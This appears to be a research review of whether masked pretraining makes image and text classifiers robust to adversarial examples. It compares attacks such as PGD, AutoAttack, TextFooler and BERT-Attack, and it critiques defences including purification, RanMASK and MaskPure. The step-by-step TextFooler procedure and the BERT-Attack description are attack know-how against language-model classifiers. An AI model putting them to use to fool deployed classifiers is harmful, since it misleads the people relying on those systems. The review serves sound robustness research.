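| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT (visual tokens) | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo (perceptual tokens) | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE (pixels) | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

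MAE, the masked model that predicts pixels, has the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under every attack that leaves measurable differences between the models. PeCo beats the supervised model by five points under PGD at the smaller budget, but both PeCo and BEiT do worse than the supervised model under AutoAttack. The order changed again when Huang and colleagues limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At the smaller of two such budgets, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.2% for BEiT, 15.9% for PeCo, 13.7% for the supervised model and 5.9% for MAE. Masking therefore has no consistent effect on robustness across these methods.

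AutoAttack reduces every model's accuracy to 0.4% or less with a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual size. The table therefore compares undefended models, none of which would be safe against a capable attacker.

### Is the reconstruction target to blame?

Huang and colleagues think MAE is vulnerable because it predicts pixels. The low frequencies in an image carry broad areas of light and colour, while the high frequencies carry fine texture and noise. A network that reproduces exact pixel values must capture fine detail, whereas BEiT and PeCo only predict which visual token a patch belongs to. Typical adversarial perturbations consist largely of medium and high frequencies, so they would do most damage to a network that relies on them.

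They tested this in two ways. First, they passed clean images through a low-pass filter, which keeps only the frequencies below a cut-off, and measured accuracy at different cut-offs. MAE lost more accuracy than the other models. Second, they converted images to frequencies and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each frequency. A large gradient means a small change in that frequency has a large effect on the loss. MAE's gradients were relatively large at medium and high frequencies.

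Both tests support the claim that MAE relies more on fine detail, but neither shows that this reliance causes its losses under attack. A more direct experiment would restrict the attack to low frequencies and check whether MAE's disadvantage disappears. The models also differ in more than their targets. For example, BEiT's tokeniser learned from 250 million additional images. Fine-tuning may contribute too. An attack disturbed the features of all three masked models to a similar degree in the first nine of the network's twelve layers, but disturbed MAE's much more in the last three layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes those layers more in MAE, and note that MAE's usual settings use larger learning rates there.

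The best evidence for their explanation comes from changing the target within MAE. They added a second loss that compares the reconstruction with the original through the features of a small pretrained network, so that matching pixels was no longer enough. At 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD, slightly above the supervised model, and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 83.9%. The target evidently matters, although the small network also adds information from its own pretraining that plain MAE doesn't have.

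MAE is the easiest of the models to fool, even though it seems to use evidence from all over the image, which is how masked training has been argued to protect a model. PGD perturbations computed against MAE varied less from pixel to pixel than those against any other model, and it was hard to tell from them where the object was.

### Filling in the high frequencies

Huang and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. They sort the training images into 1,000 clusters by their MAE features and learn a pattern, called a prompt, for each cluster. Each prompt contains only medium and high frequencies and is trained to make the classifier more accurate on its cluster's labelled images. At test time, the program finds the cluster nearest to the input, adds that cluster's prompt, and combines the classifier's scores for the image with and without the prompt. The prompts are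 meant to occupy the frequencies that an attacker would otherwise exploit.

At 1/255, accuracy under PGD rises from 1.9% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. Prompts restricted to low and medium frequencies reach only 2.6%, as the explanation would predict. The 69.3% overstates the robustness, though, because PGD can't account for the choice of nearest cluster, which is abrupt and has no useful gradient. When Huang and colleagues replaced that choice with a smooth approximation, accuracy under PGD fell to 53.8%.

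They argue that the defence doesn't merely hide gradients, since accuracy under a different attack, Carlini and Wagner's, rose from 56.8% to 68.6% with the smooth version. The AutoAttack results are evidence against this. The smooth version's accuracy under AutoAttack is 14.0%, so for about 40% of all images there is a successful perturbation within the budget that PGD failed to find. The original version's accuracy is 15.9%, which is a real improvement on MAE's 0.0% but a far smaller one than the PGD figures suggest.

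### Do other comparisons agree?

Studies disagree about how other pretraining methods rank in robustness, which is a reason for caution about any single ranking. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) compared supervised and contrastive models in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. Contrastive training pushes all images apart, including images of the same class, and they argue that this spreads each class out and leaves many images close to a decision boundary. With a ViT-B/16 and PGD at 1/255, their supervised model kept 27.5% accuracy and MoCo v3 kept 2.4%. Huang and colleagues found the opposite order at the same budget, with 8.8% for the supervised model and 11.9% for MoCo v3.

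The two groups evidently trained their models differently, since MoCo v3 had a clean accuracy of 76.7% in one study and 83.1% in the other. Even the supervised models, whose clean accuracy was nearly the same, differed in accuracy under attack by almost 19 points, more than the gap between MAE and any other method in Huang and colleagues' table. The details of supervised training and of the attack can therefore matter more than the choice of pretraining.

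Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' result. They tested seven label-free methods, none of them masked, mostly with the convolutional network ResNet-50. Averaged over their attacks on ImageNet, MoCo v3 scored 40.5% and the supervised model 34.5%, though DINO, SimCLR and SwAV scored below the supervised model. With a Vision Transformer instead, MoCo v3 was less robust and DINO more robust, so the architecture accounts for some of the disagreement. On other datasets, label-free pretraining had a clear advantage with a frozen encoder, but that advantage shrank considerably after fine-tuning.

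A model's tolerance of random damage is again a poor guide to its resistance to attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that DINO and similar models handle image corruption better than supervised models do, but that DINO is no more secure against adversarial examples.

### Noise instead of masks

None of these comparisons isolates masking, because the methods differ in too many other ways. You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, came closer by keeping MAE's architecture and pixel target and changing how they damaged the input. Their noisy image modelling adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel and trains the network to restore the whole image:

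$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D\bigl(g(f(x+\sigma\epsilon)),\, x\bigr)\right]$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $\epsilon$ the noise and $D$ a measure of the difference between two images. The noise level $\sigma$ varies at random from image to image, with an average of 75 on the scale from 0 to 255.

After pretraining, the decoder becomes part of a defence. The defence adds fresh noise to an incoming image, which may carry an attack, denoises it with the encoder and decoder, and passes the result to a classifier. At $\sigma = 140$, the noise is typically 35 times as large as the attacker's limit of 4, so it should drown out the perturbation, and the denoiser can then remove both. You et al. tried the equivalent with MAE by hiding 75% of the attacked image and letting MAE fill it in. The table gives accuracies in percent for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The attacks use 10 steps of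 PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Model and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, no defence | 83.1 | 28.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Noise-trained, no defence | 82.6 | 31.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MAE, mask and reconstruct | 45.0 | 36.4 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| Noise-trained, denoise at σ = 70 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 34.6 | 23.2 |
| Noise-trained, denoise at σ = 140 | 70.7 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 57.0 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
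| Adversarial training from MAE | 69.7 | 51.8 | 39.7 | 34.6 |

The first two rows show the effect of pretraining alone. The model pretrained with noise is slightly more robust to the one-step attack than the model pretrained with masks, but AutoAttack defeats both completely.

MAE does worse than the noise-trained models when the defence includes reconstructing the image. It reconstructs the image from visible patches that still carry the perturbation. Its reconstructions are also less faithful than the denoiser's, even when the denoiser starts from images too noisy for people to recognise. However, You et al. describe fine-tuning the classifier on reconstructed images only for the noise-trained models. Without that step, a classifier is likely to do badly on MAE's blurry output, so the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of masking.

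The denoising defence matched adversarial training in this experiment, and users can trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing $\sigma$, without retraining. You et al. acknowledge that more careful adversarial training, with longer schedules, achieves much higher robustness.

### Adversarial examples in masked pretraining

Another approach keeps the masks and makes the visible patches adversarial. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues perturbed those patches to raise MAE's reconstruction error and trained the model to recover the clean image. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 was 8.4% under PGD, up from 1.9%, but still 0.0% under AutoAttack.

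#### MIMIR

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, use the same kind of task with two additions: a penalty during pretraining, and adversarial training afterwards. The pretraining objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lVert g(f(x+\delta)) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta;\, z)\right]$$

where the encoder $f$ receives only 25% of the patches of the attacked image, and $z$ is its output. The mutual information $I(x+\delta; z)$ measures how much $z$ reveals about the attacked image. Reconstruction rewards the encoder for keeping information about the clean image, so the penalty should mainly squeeze out information about the perturbation.

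Xu and colleagues support this with a bound. Let $p_e$ be the probability that some fixed classifier gives the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. If all $K$ labels are equally common, then

$$\log_2 K - H_b(p_e) - p_e\log_2(K-1) \;\le\; I(x+\delta;\, z)$$

where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With ten classes, the left side is 3.32 bits if the labels always agree and 0.74 bits if they differ half the time. Reducing the mutual information to 0.74 bits therefore forces the labels to differ in at least half of all cases. That is desirable when the attack has produced a wrong label and the reconstruction restores the right one. But a reconstruction that has lost the object altogether also changes the label, and the bound does not distinguish between the two. A second argument, that the penalty removes only information about the perturbation, assumes that the perturbation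 is independent of the image. PGD computes a new perturbation for every image, so the assumption fails for the attacks that matter most here.

The experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues pretrained a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet in several ways, then adversarially fine-tuned each version for 100 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255. The third column gives the number of attack steps used to create each training example during fine-tuning.

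| Pretraining | Clean (%) | Attack steps in fine-tuning | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 1 | 31.4 |
| Supervised | 67.0 | 1 | 33.7 |
| MAE | 70.0 | 1 | 35.6 |
| MIMIR | 71.0 | 1 | 37.2 |
| MIMIR without the penalty | 70.0 | 2 | 36.9 |
| MIMIR | 70.8 | 2 | 38.2 |

Plain MAE accounts for most of the benefit. It raises robust accuracy by 4.2 points over a model without pretraining and by 1.9 points over a model pretrained on labels. Adversarial images and the penalty together add another 1.6 points, and in the two-step rows the penalty accounts for 1.3 points. Adversarial images helped more on the small images of CIFAR-10, where they raised accuracy under PGD from 42.3% to 46.3%. The penalty raised it further to 47.6%, but a penalty 100 times as strong lowered it to 43.2%, so the weight $\lambda$ needs careful tuning.

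Fine-tuning mattered more than any of this. A stronger training attack and 300 epochs instead of 100 raised MIMIR's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 37.2% to 46.1%. The best earlier result Xu and colleagues list for a plain Vision Transformer of this size is 44.0%. With the base-size model, MIMIR reached 54.3%, compared with 50.3% for an earlier method that also combined pretraining and adversarial training.

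When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images instead, the small model's ImageNet accuracy under PGD was only 0.18% after MIMIR pretraining and 0.05% after MAE pretraining. Even MIMIR, which is designed to resist attacks, therefore gave no useful protection once ordinary fine-tuning had changed the encoder.

The MIMIR paper also tests two attacks designed specifically for the method. One aims to raise the mutual information along with the classification loss, and it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly, from 56.6% under ordinary PGD to 56.3%. The other pushes the encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values and was much weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 78.4%. AutoAttack was stronger than either, leaving 53.2% for a model with the same PGD score. These results are reassuring because MIMIR's final model is an ordinary classifier, with the decoder and the penalty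 removed, so it has no extra components that could mislead standard attacks.

#### AEMIM

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AEMIM*, add adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The network learns to reconstruct each clean image $x$ both from its own visible patches and from those of an adversarial version $x_a$:

$$\min\;\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(F_c(x^m),\,x\bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(F_a(x_a^m),\,x\bigr)$$

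The superscript $m$ stands for masking. $F_c$ and $F_a$ are the same network except for their normalisation layers, which rescale the features. Separate layers avoid mixing the statistics of the two kinds of input. The attack takes two steps to move the encoder's features away from those of the clean image, within a budget of 2/255. It does not target the reconstruction error because, in early trials, that led the network to favour the adversarial task at the expense of the original one.

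After ordinary fine-tuning, a base-size model pretrained with AEMIM for 800 epochs reached 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 83.6% for one pretrained with MAE for 1,600 epochs, which took similar training compute. Under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 0.5/255, accuracy was 16.0% with AEMIM and 11.9% with MAE. Under FGSM, AEMIM was more accurate at 1/255 (44.3% against 42.8%) but less accurate at 8/255 (32.1% against 33.0%). Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that larger PGD budgets quickly reduce accuracy to zero. Huang and colleagues' supervised model, which is only roughly comparable, scored 26.2% at a budget close to 0.5/255, so AEMIM probably closes only part of the gap between MAE and supervised training.

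Neither method's paper includes an ablation that isolates masking. Xiang and colleagues varied the budget, the attack and the separate layers, and Xu and colleagues varied the adversarial images and the penalty. Measuring what the masks contribute would require training the same network to reconstruct clean images from unmasked adversarial ones.

### A starting point for adversarial training

Masked pretraining helps most clearly when adversarial training follows it. In You and colleagues' experiments, starting from MAE rather than random weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.5% to 34.6%. Starting from the noise-trained model gave 34.8%, so the benefit does not depend on masks. Adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, which is short for a network learning from scratch. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, with 100 epochs and a smaller model, MAE added 4.2 points instead of 15.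 Part of the benefit may therefore be a head start that longer training would reduce. Xu and colleagues also mention that pretraining with SimMIM, a masked method similar to MAE, in one case gave about the same result as starting from scratch.

Pretraining should be especially valuable when labelled data is scarce. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this case with 40 pretrained models and six datasets of about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Its experiments include three ways of adapting a model with adversarial examples: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. The tests cover clean images, common corruptions and three kinds of adversarial attack.

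After 50 epochs, the best model was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on a large labelled collection. Models that had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet took the top three places in the two settings that required less compute, which fits the theory that a frozen or barely changed encoder passes on its sensitivities. MAE was one of the 40 models but was not among the leaders in any setting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, though, because architecture may explain much of the difference. The four models pretrained on images without labels were MAE, DINO and two versions of the masked model EVA-02, all transformers, and convolutional networks did best on every dataset.

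### Detecting and repairing attacked images

A pretrained MAE can also protect a separate classifier. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called DRAM that does this. Its MAE was trained only on clean images, so it should reconstruct attacked ones less accurately. DRAM detects attacks by comparing reconstruction errors with those of clean images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how much two distributions differ.

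DRAM detected 82% of attacked ImageNet images, averaged over eight attacks. It did best against large perturbations, detecting 98% for PGD at 16/255, and worst against two attacks that limit the perturbation's total length, detecting 57% and 59%. At these detection rates, it also flagged 20% of clean images. If 100 of every 10,000 images were attacked, DRAM would flag about 82 of them along with 1,980 clean ones, so only 4% of the flagged images would be attacked.

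Repair works like an attack in reverse. Given a suspicious image $u$, DRAM looks for a small correction that makes the image easier for MAE to reconstruct:

$$\delta_{\text{rev}} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}(u+\delta)$$

The classifier then receives $u+\delta_{\text{rev}}$. For an ordinary ResNet-50 under PGD at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 0.0% to 21.3%. Similar corrections based on a contrastive loss or on predicting an image's rotation left accuracy below 2%. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DRAM raised accuracy from 20.4% to 23.2%. In these tests, the attacker targeted the classifier without knowing about the repair.

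Tsai and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about MAE and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(u,y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}(u)$$

This attacker tries to fool the classifier while keeping the image easy to reconstruct. Increasing $\lambda$ made the attack less effective, and the DRAM paper concludes that it is hard to deceive both models at once. But this objective leaves out the repair step. To defeat the repair, an attacker would maximise the classifier's loss on the repaired image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(u+\delta_{\text{rev}}(u),\,y)$, accounting for how each pixel of $u$ affects the correction $\delta_{\text{rev}}(u)$. DRAM's resistance to a fully adaptive attack is therefore still unknown.

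*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) classes this kind of repair as purification. Later purifiers train the masked model to purify images instead of reusing one trained only on clean images. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) describes a purifier that masks and rebuilds patches. It is also trained on simulated remnants of an attack, since a perturbation that survives the repair can still mislead the classifier. The purifier in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) combines a loss for removing perturbations with one for preserving the image's content.

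Purifiers like these need tests against attackers who anticipate them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested a group of purifiers, most of them based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. Each worked well against ordinary PGD. But when the attacker ran a simple PGD-style attack through one suitable purifier, the resulting images also fooled classifiers protected by the others. So an attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. The denoising defence from You and colleagues works on the same principle as the diffusion purifiers, so its 33.7% under AutoAttack may not hold up against such an attack.

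## Does masking protect text models from word changes?

Masked pretraining alone does not protect a text classifier. Attacks that replace a small share of the words have reduced fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from about 90% to about 10%. Masking helps more at test time, when a program hides different words in many copies of a text and uses the label the classifier gives most often. If the program hides enough words, that label is guaranteed not to change, but only when an attacker replaces just a few words.

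### Attacks on fine-tuned BERT

Most text attacks try out replacement words one at a time. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores for each class:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms.
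3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, or that change the meaning of the text too much according to a separate similarity model.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted class, use the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT and two smaller networks without masked pretraining: a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

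| Task | BERT | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 86.0 → 11.5 | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9 → 13.6 | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0 → 6.6 | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2 → 12.5 | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 |
| Fake news | 97.8 → 19.3 | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 |

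BERT did better than the other two models on every task, and TextFooler had to change more words to fool it. On IMDB, TextFooler replaced 6.1% of the words to fool BERT and 3.5% to fool the convolutional network. This is the reverse of the result for images, where MAE was easier to attack than a model trained only on labels. But BERT is also a much larger network with a different architecture, so the masked objective may not be the reason for its advantage.

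More masked pretraining doesn't consistently help. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, attacked both models with TextFooler. Under attack, BERT was more accurate on IMDB (5.9% versus 0.5%), but RoBERTa was more accurate on AG News (23.9% versus 16.8%). A cleaner test of masking would be to attack models that differ in little besides their training objective, such as the masked and left-to-right encoders that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on the same data.

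A masked language model can also help the attacker. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used the original BERT to find replacements that fool a fine-tuned BERT. The attack ranks words by masking each one and measuring the drop in the correct class's score. It then gives BERT the whole sentence, with nothing masked, and takes the most probable words at the chosen position as candidates. Leaving the word in place keeps the candidates close to its meaning, whereas if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT can make predictions for visible words because its pretraining sometimes left the word to be predicted unchanged.

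BERT-Attack reduced accuracy slightly further than TextFooler, to 11.4% on IMDB and 10.6% on AG News, and needed fewer changes. On the fake-news task, it reduced accuracy to 15.5% by replacing 1.1% of the words, while TextFooler replaced 11.7%. Linyang Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers of long texts rely on a few words.

Some of these successes may not be real classifier errors, because replacing words can change what a text means. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether successful adversarial texts kept their original meaning. For TextFooler, 85% of the IMDB texts passed, but only 58% of the AG News texts did, where the attack has to replace a larger share of the words. Excluding the texts that failed would still leave many real errors.

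These attacks date from 2019 and 2020, but later encoders are vulnerable too. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested BGE-M3, a text encoder for search whose pretraining combines MAE-style masked reconstruction with contrastive learning. Keyword stuffing, which puts a search query's words at the start of a document to raise its rank, succeeded in 97.6% of cases.

### RanMASK: a vote over masked copies

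If masking hides the attacker's words, the classifier can't be misled by them. A program doesn't know which words those are, but it can hide words at random many times over. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, turned this into a defence called RanMASK:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on labelled texts in which a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, is masked.
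2. At test time, make many copies of the incoming text and mask the same share of words in each, with a fresh random choice every time.
3. Classify every copy.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

In their example, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". Each masked copy of the altered sentence keeps three of its five words. The model classifies three of the five copies as positive, one as negative and one as neutral, so the final answer is positive.

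#### Deriving the guarantee

Suppose the text has $L$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker has replaced $d$. Apply the same mask to the original text and the attacked one. If the mask hides all $d$ replaced words, the two copies are identical and the classifier must give them the same class. Only a mask that leaves at least one replaced word visible can change a vote. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{L-d}{k}$ of them avoid every replaced word, so the probability that at least one replaced word survives is

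$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{L-d}{k}}{\binom{L}{k}}$$

In the worst case, the attack switches the votes of all these exposed copies from the correct class to another class. If $p$ is the correct class's share of the vote before the attack, its share afterward is therefore at least $p - \Delta$.

In a 20-word text where each copy leaves two words visible and the attacker replaces two words, $\Delta = 1 - 153/190 \approx 0.195$. A class with 0.80 of the vote then keeps at least 0.605, still a majority, so no two replacements can change the answer. The lower bound is 0.516 for three replacements and 0.432 for four, so the certificate for this text covers the replacement of any three or fewer words.

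The argument holds for any classifier and any replacement words, so it covers misspellings as well as synonyms. An earlier certified defence, SAFER, works only if the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. But the argument requires heavy masking. With one replaced word, $\Delta = k/L$, so if each copy keeps at least half of the words, the replaced word is visible in at least half of the copies and the attacker could in principle decide the vote.

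*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related defence that masks each token independently with probability $q$. If five tokens are changed and $q = 0.9$, all five are masked in about 59% of the copies, whatever the length of the text, as with randomly dropped edges in a graph. RanMASK's figure is 60% for a 43-word text with four words visible.

Zeng and colleagues use a tighter bound, $p - \beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the exposed copies that voted for the correct class before the attack. The bound is tighter because changing a copy that was already wrong can't take a vote away from the correct class. If $\beta$ is 0.8 in the example with two replacements, the remaining share is 0.644 instead of 0.605. However, they estimate $\beta$ by averaging over randomly chosen positions, while an attacker chooses the most informative words. Copies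 that show those words may have voted correctly more often than average. If so, the estimate is too low and the certificate overstates the model's robustness. Setting $\beta = 1$ avoids this problem.

#### Sampling and its confidence

A long text has too many masked versions to classify them all, so RanMASK estimates the vote from a sample. It uses 1,000 masked copies to pick the class and 5,000 to estimate that class's share of the vote, then replaces the estimate with a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. If 4,000 of 5,000 copies vote for a class, the limit is about 0.79, and the certificate for the 20-word text still covers three words. With the same share from only 100 copies, the limit is about 0.72, and the certificate covers only two words.

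#### How many words, and at what cost?

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK, with RoBERTa as the base classifier, on AG News and on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The certified number is the largest number of word replacements for which the method guarantees a correct answer on at least half of the texts.

| Words masked | AG News accuracy (%) | AG News certified words | SST2 accuracy (%) | SST2 certified words |
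|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

How much masking lowers clean accuracy depends on the task. A news story contains many words that indicate its topic, so a few visible ones are often enough to classify it. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word such as "love", and at a mask ratio of 90% that word is missing from nine copies in ten, so the classifier does no better than guessing.

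The certificates at 40% masking can't be right. Any given word is visible in about 60% of the copies, and the other 40% can't form a majority, whichever version of the bound applies. The cause seems to be the published procedure, which adds one to $d$ after every successful check and returns the first value that fails. If the experiments followed it, every certificate in the table is one word too high, and the best result on AG News is four words.

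#### Votes that hide the scores

RanMASK also improves accuracy under actual attacks, although reporting its answer as a vote can exaggerate the improvement. TextFooler changes one word at a time and keeps changes that lower the correct class's score. If nearly all the masked copies vote the same way, replacing one word may not change the reported vote, so the attack gets no information about which replacements help. Averaging the classifier's scores over the copies provides that information again.

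The difference between voting and averaging scores is largest with light masking. On AG News, the TextFooler attack reduced an undefended BERT to 5.6% accuracy. RanMASK with 5% of the words masked scored 68.6% with votes but 13.2% with averaged scores. With 90% masked, it scored 51.9% with votes and 47.3% with averaged scores. Voting makes the lightly masked version look better even though that version can certify almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for research, but expect votes to help in deployed systems.

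One variant masks words more often when a language model finds them improbable, since attackers tend to introduce such words. On SST2, this raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. The guarantee doesn't extend to this variant, because the attacker's words influence which positions the program masks.

#### What masked pretraining contributes

The guarantee comes from the vote, not from pretraining, but it is useful only if the classifier classifies most of the masked copies correctly. Zeng and colleagues chose BERT and RoBERTa because these models had already been pretrained on masked text. Fine-tuning on masked texts also helps, since the defence hides up to 90% of the words and BERT's pretraining selected only 15%. Testing RanMASK with a left-to-right model as the base classifier would show how much masked pretraining adds.

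### Insertions, deletions and reordering

RanMASK's guarantee covers only word replacements because it compares two texts position by position. Inserting a word at the start of a text shifts every other word by one position, so the two versions may differ at nearly every position.

*Text-CRS* extends certification to other changes by using a different kind of noise for each. It shuffles the words to certify against reordering, and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors to certify against insertion. For deletion, it blanks each word's vector with a probability of 30% to 70%, which is a form of masking. For substitution, it randomly replaces words with synonyms, choosing closer ones more often.

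Xinyu Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies for BERT on IMDB, at the lowest noise level and with 99.9% confidence, of 89.6% for substitution, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. The undefended model's clean accuracy was 91.5%. The certified accuracies count correct predictions however small the certified change, and they fall to zero as the required size grows. For insertions, the size is a distance between word vectors, which is hard to translate into a number of words.

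The two methods also certify robustness to different kinds of substitution. A typical Text-CRS certificate for a 50-word text allows the attacker to replace every word, but only with one of its four nearest synonyms. RanMASK allows the attacker to use any replacement, but for only a few words.

### MaskPure: masking and refilling

RanMASK needs a separate classifier, trained on masked text, for each mask ratio. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) avoids this by filling in the masked tokens before classification. It makes 11 copies of the text, masks 30% of the tokens in each, and replaces them with BERT's predictions. An ordinary classifier then labels the refilled copies. This BERT is separate from the classifier and is fine-tuned on text from the same dataset so that its predictions resemble normal inputs. The method is a form of purification, similar to the image defences that mask or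 add noise to an image and then reconstruct it.

Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the 11 results: averaging the classifier's scores, reporting each class's share of the votes, and reporting only the winner, with a score of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. On AG News, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 16.5% accuracy, while MaskPure scored 53.5% with averaged scores, 69.3% with vote shares and 84.0% with only the winner. The copies go through the same masking and refilling each time, so the 30-point gain from reporting only the winner instead of averaged scores probably comes from withholding information from the attack. Gietz and Kalita call for attacks that can cope with voting.

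MaskPure's clean accuracy stayed at about 96%, higher than RanMASK's with heavy masking. The comparison under attack is less informative because the RanMASK scores listed with MaskPure's results, 68.6% and 77.1%, match those of RanMASK with 5% masking and voting. MaskPure's IMDB results are also uncertain because they rest on only 100 texts.

RanMASK's guarantee also holds for MaskPure if the refilling model always fills the same masked text in the same way, because two copies that are identical after masking are then identical after refilling. RanMASK's limit on mask ratios applies too. Gietz and Kalita report a certificate of one word at their usual mask ratio of 30%. But a replaced word survives in about 70% of the copies at that ratio, so the bound can't guarantee even one word. At 60%, they report a certificate of two words and 94.0% clean accuracy.

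Refilling may also add words that support the wrong class. The program masks so little that most of the attacker's words stay visible, and BERT uses them when it fills the gaps.

### RSMI: noise and targeted masks

RSMI, the defence that Moon and colleagues propose, chooses which words to mask by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector. It masks a few of the words with the largest gradients, on the theory that the attacker has probably altered the words that influence the prediction most. It also adds Gaussian noise inside the network during both training and use. If the first few predictions for a text don't agree clearly enough, RSMI makes a larger set of copies with different masks and decides from those.

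Moon and colleagues measured what masking at test time adds by leaving it out. Accuracy under TextFooler, in percent, was as follows:

| Model and task | Undefended | RSMI without masks at test time | Full RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 5.9 | 34.9 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5 | 47.0 | 73.4 |
| BERT, AG News | 16.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 23.9 | 66.4 | 74.1 |

Masking contributed more than 20 points on IMDB but only 3 to 8 on AG News, where noise and the altered training accounted for most of the improvement. Clean accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. Moon and colleagues averaged scores when the program used the larger set of copies, so that voting wouldn't mislead the attack.

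In another experiment, they removed the noise and the extra round of copies and compared targeted masks with random ones. With one randomly masked word per copy, the attack succeeded 87% of the time against a single copy and 100% against 50 copies. They conclude that random masking had mostly confused the attack's search, because a real gain in robustness shouldn't vanish when more copies make the prediction steadier. With 50 copies, targeted masks did better than random ones for every number of masked words, but the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Hiding up to five words does little by itself, whether the words are random or targeted, and RanMASK gets its protection from hiding most of the text.

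RSMI also has a guarantee, but it covers only shifts of limited size in the word vectors. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a word may cause a shift beyond that limit, so the guarantee may not cover actual word changes.

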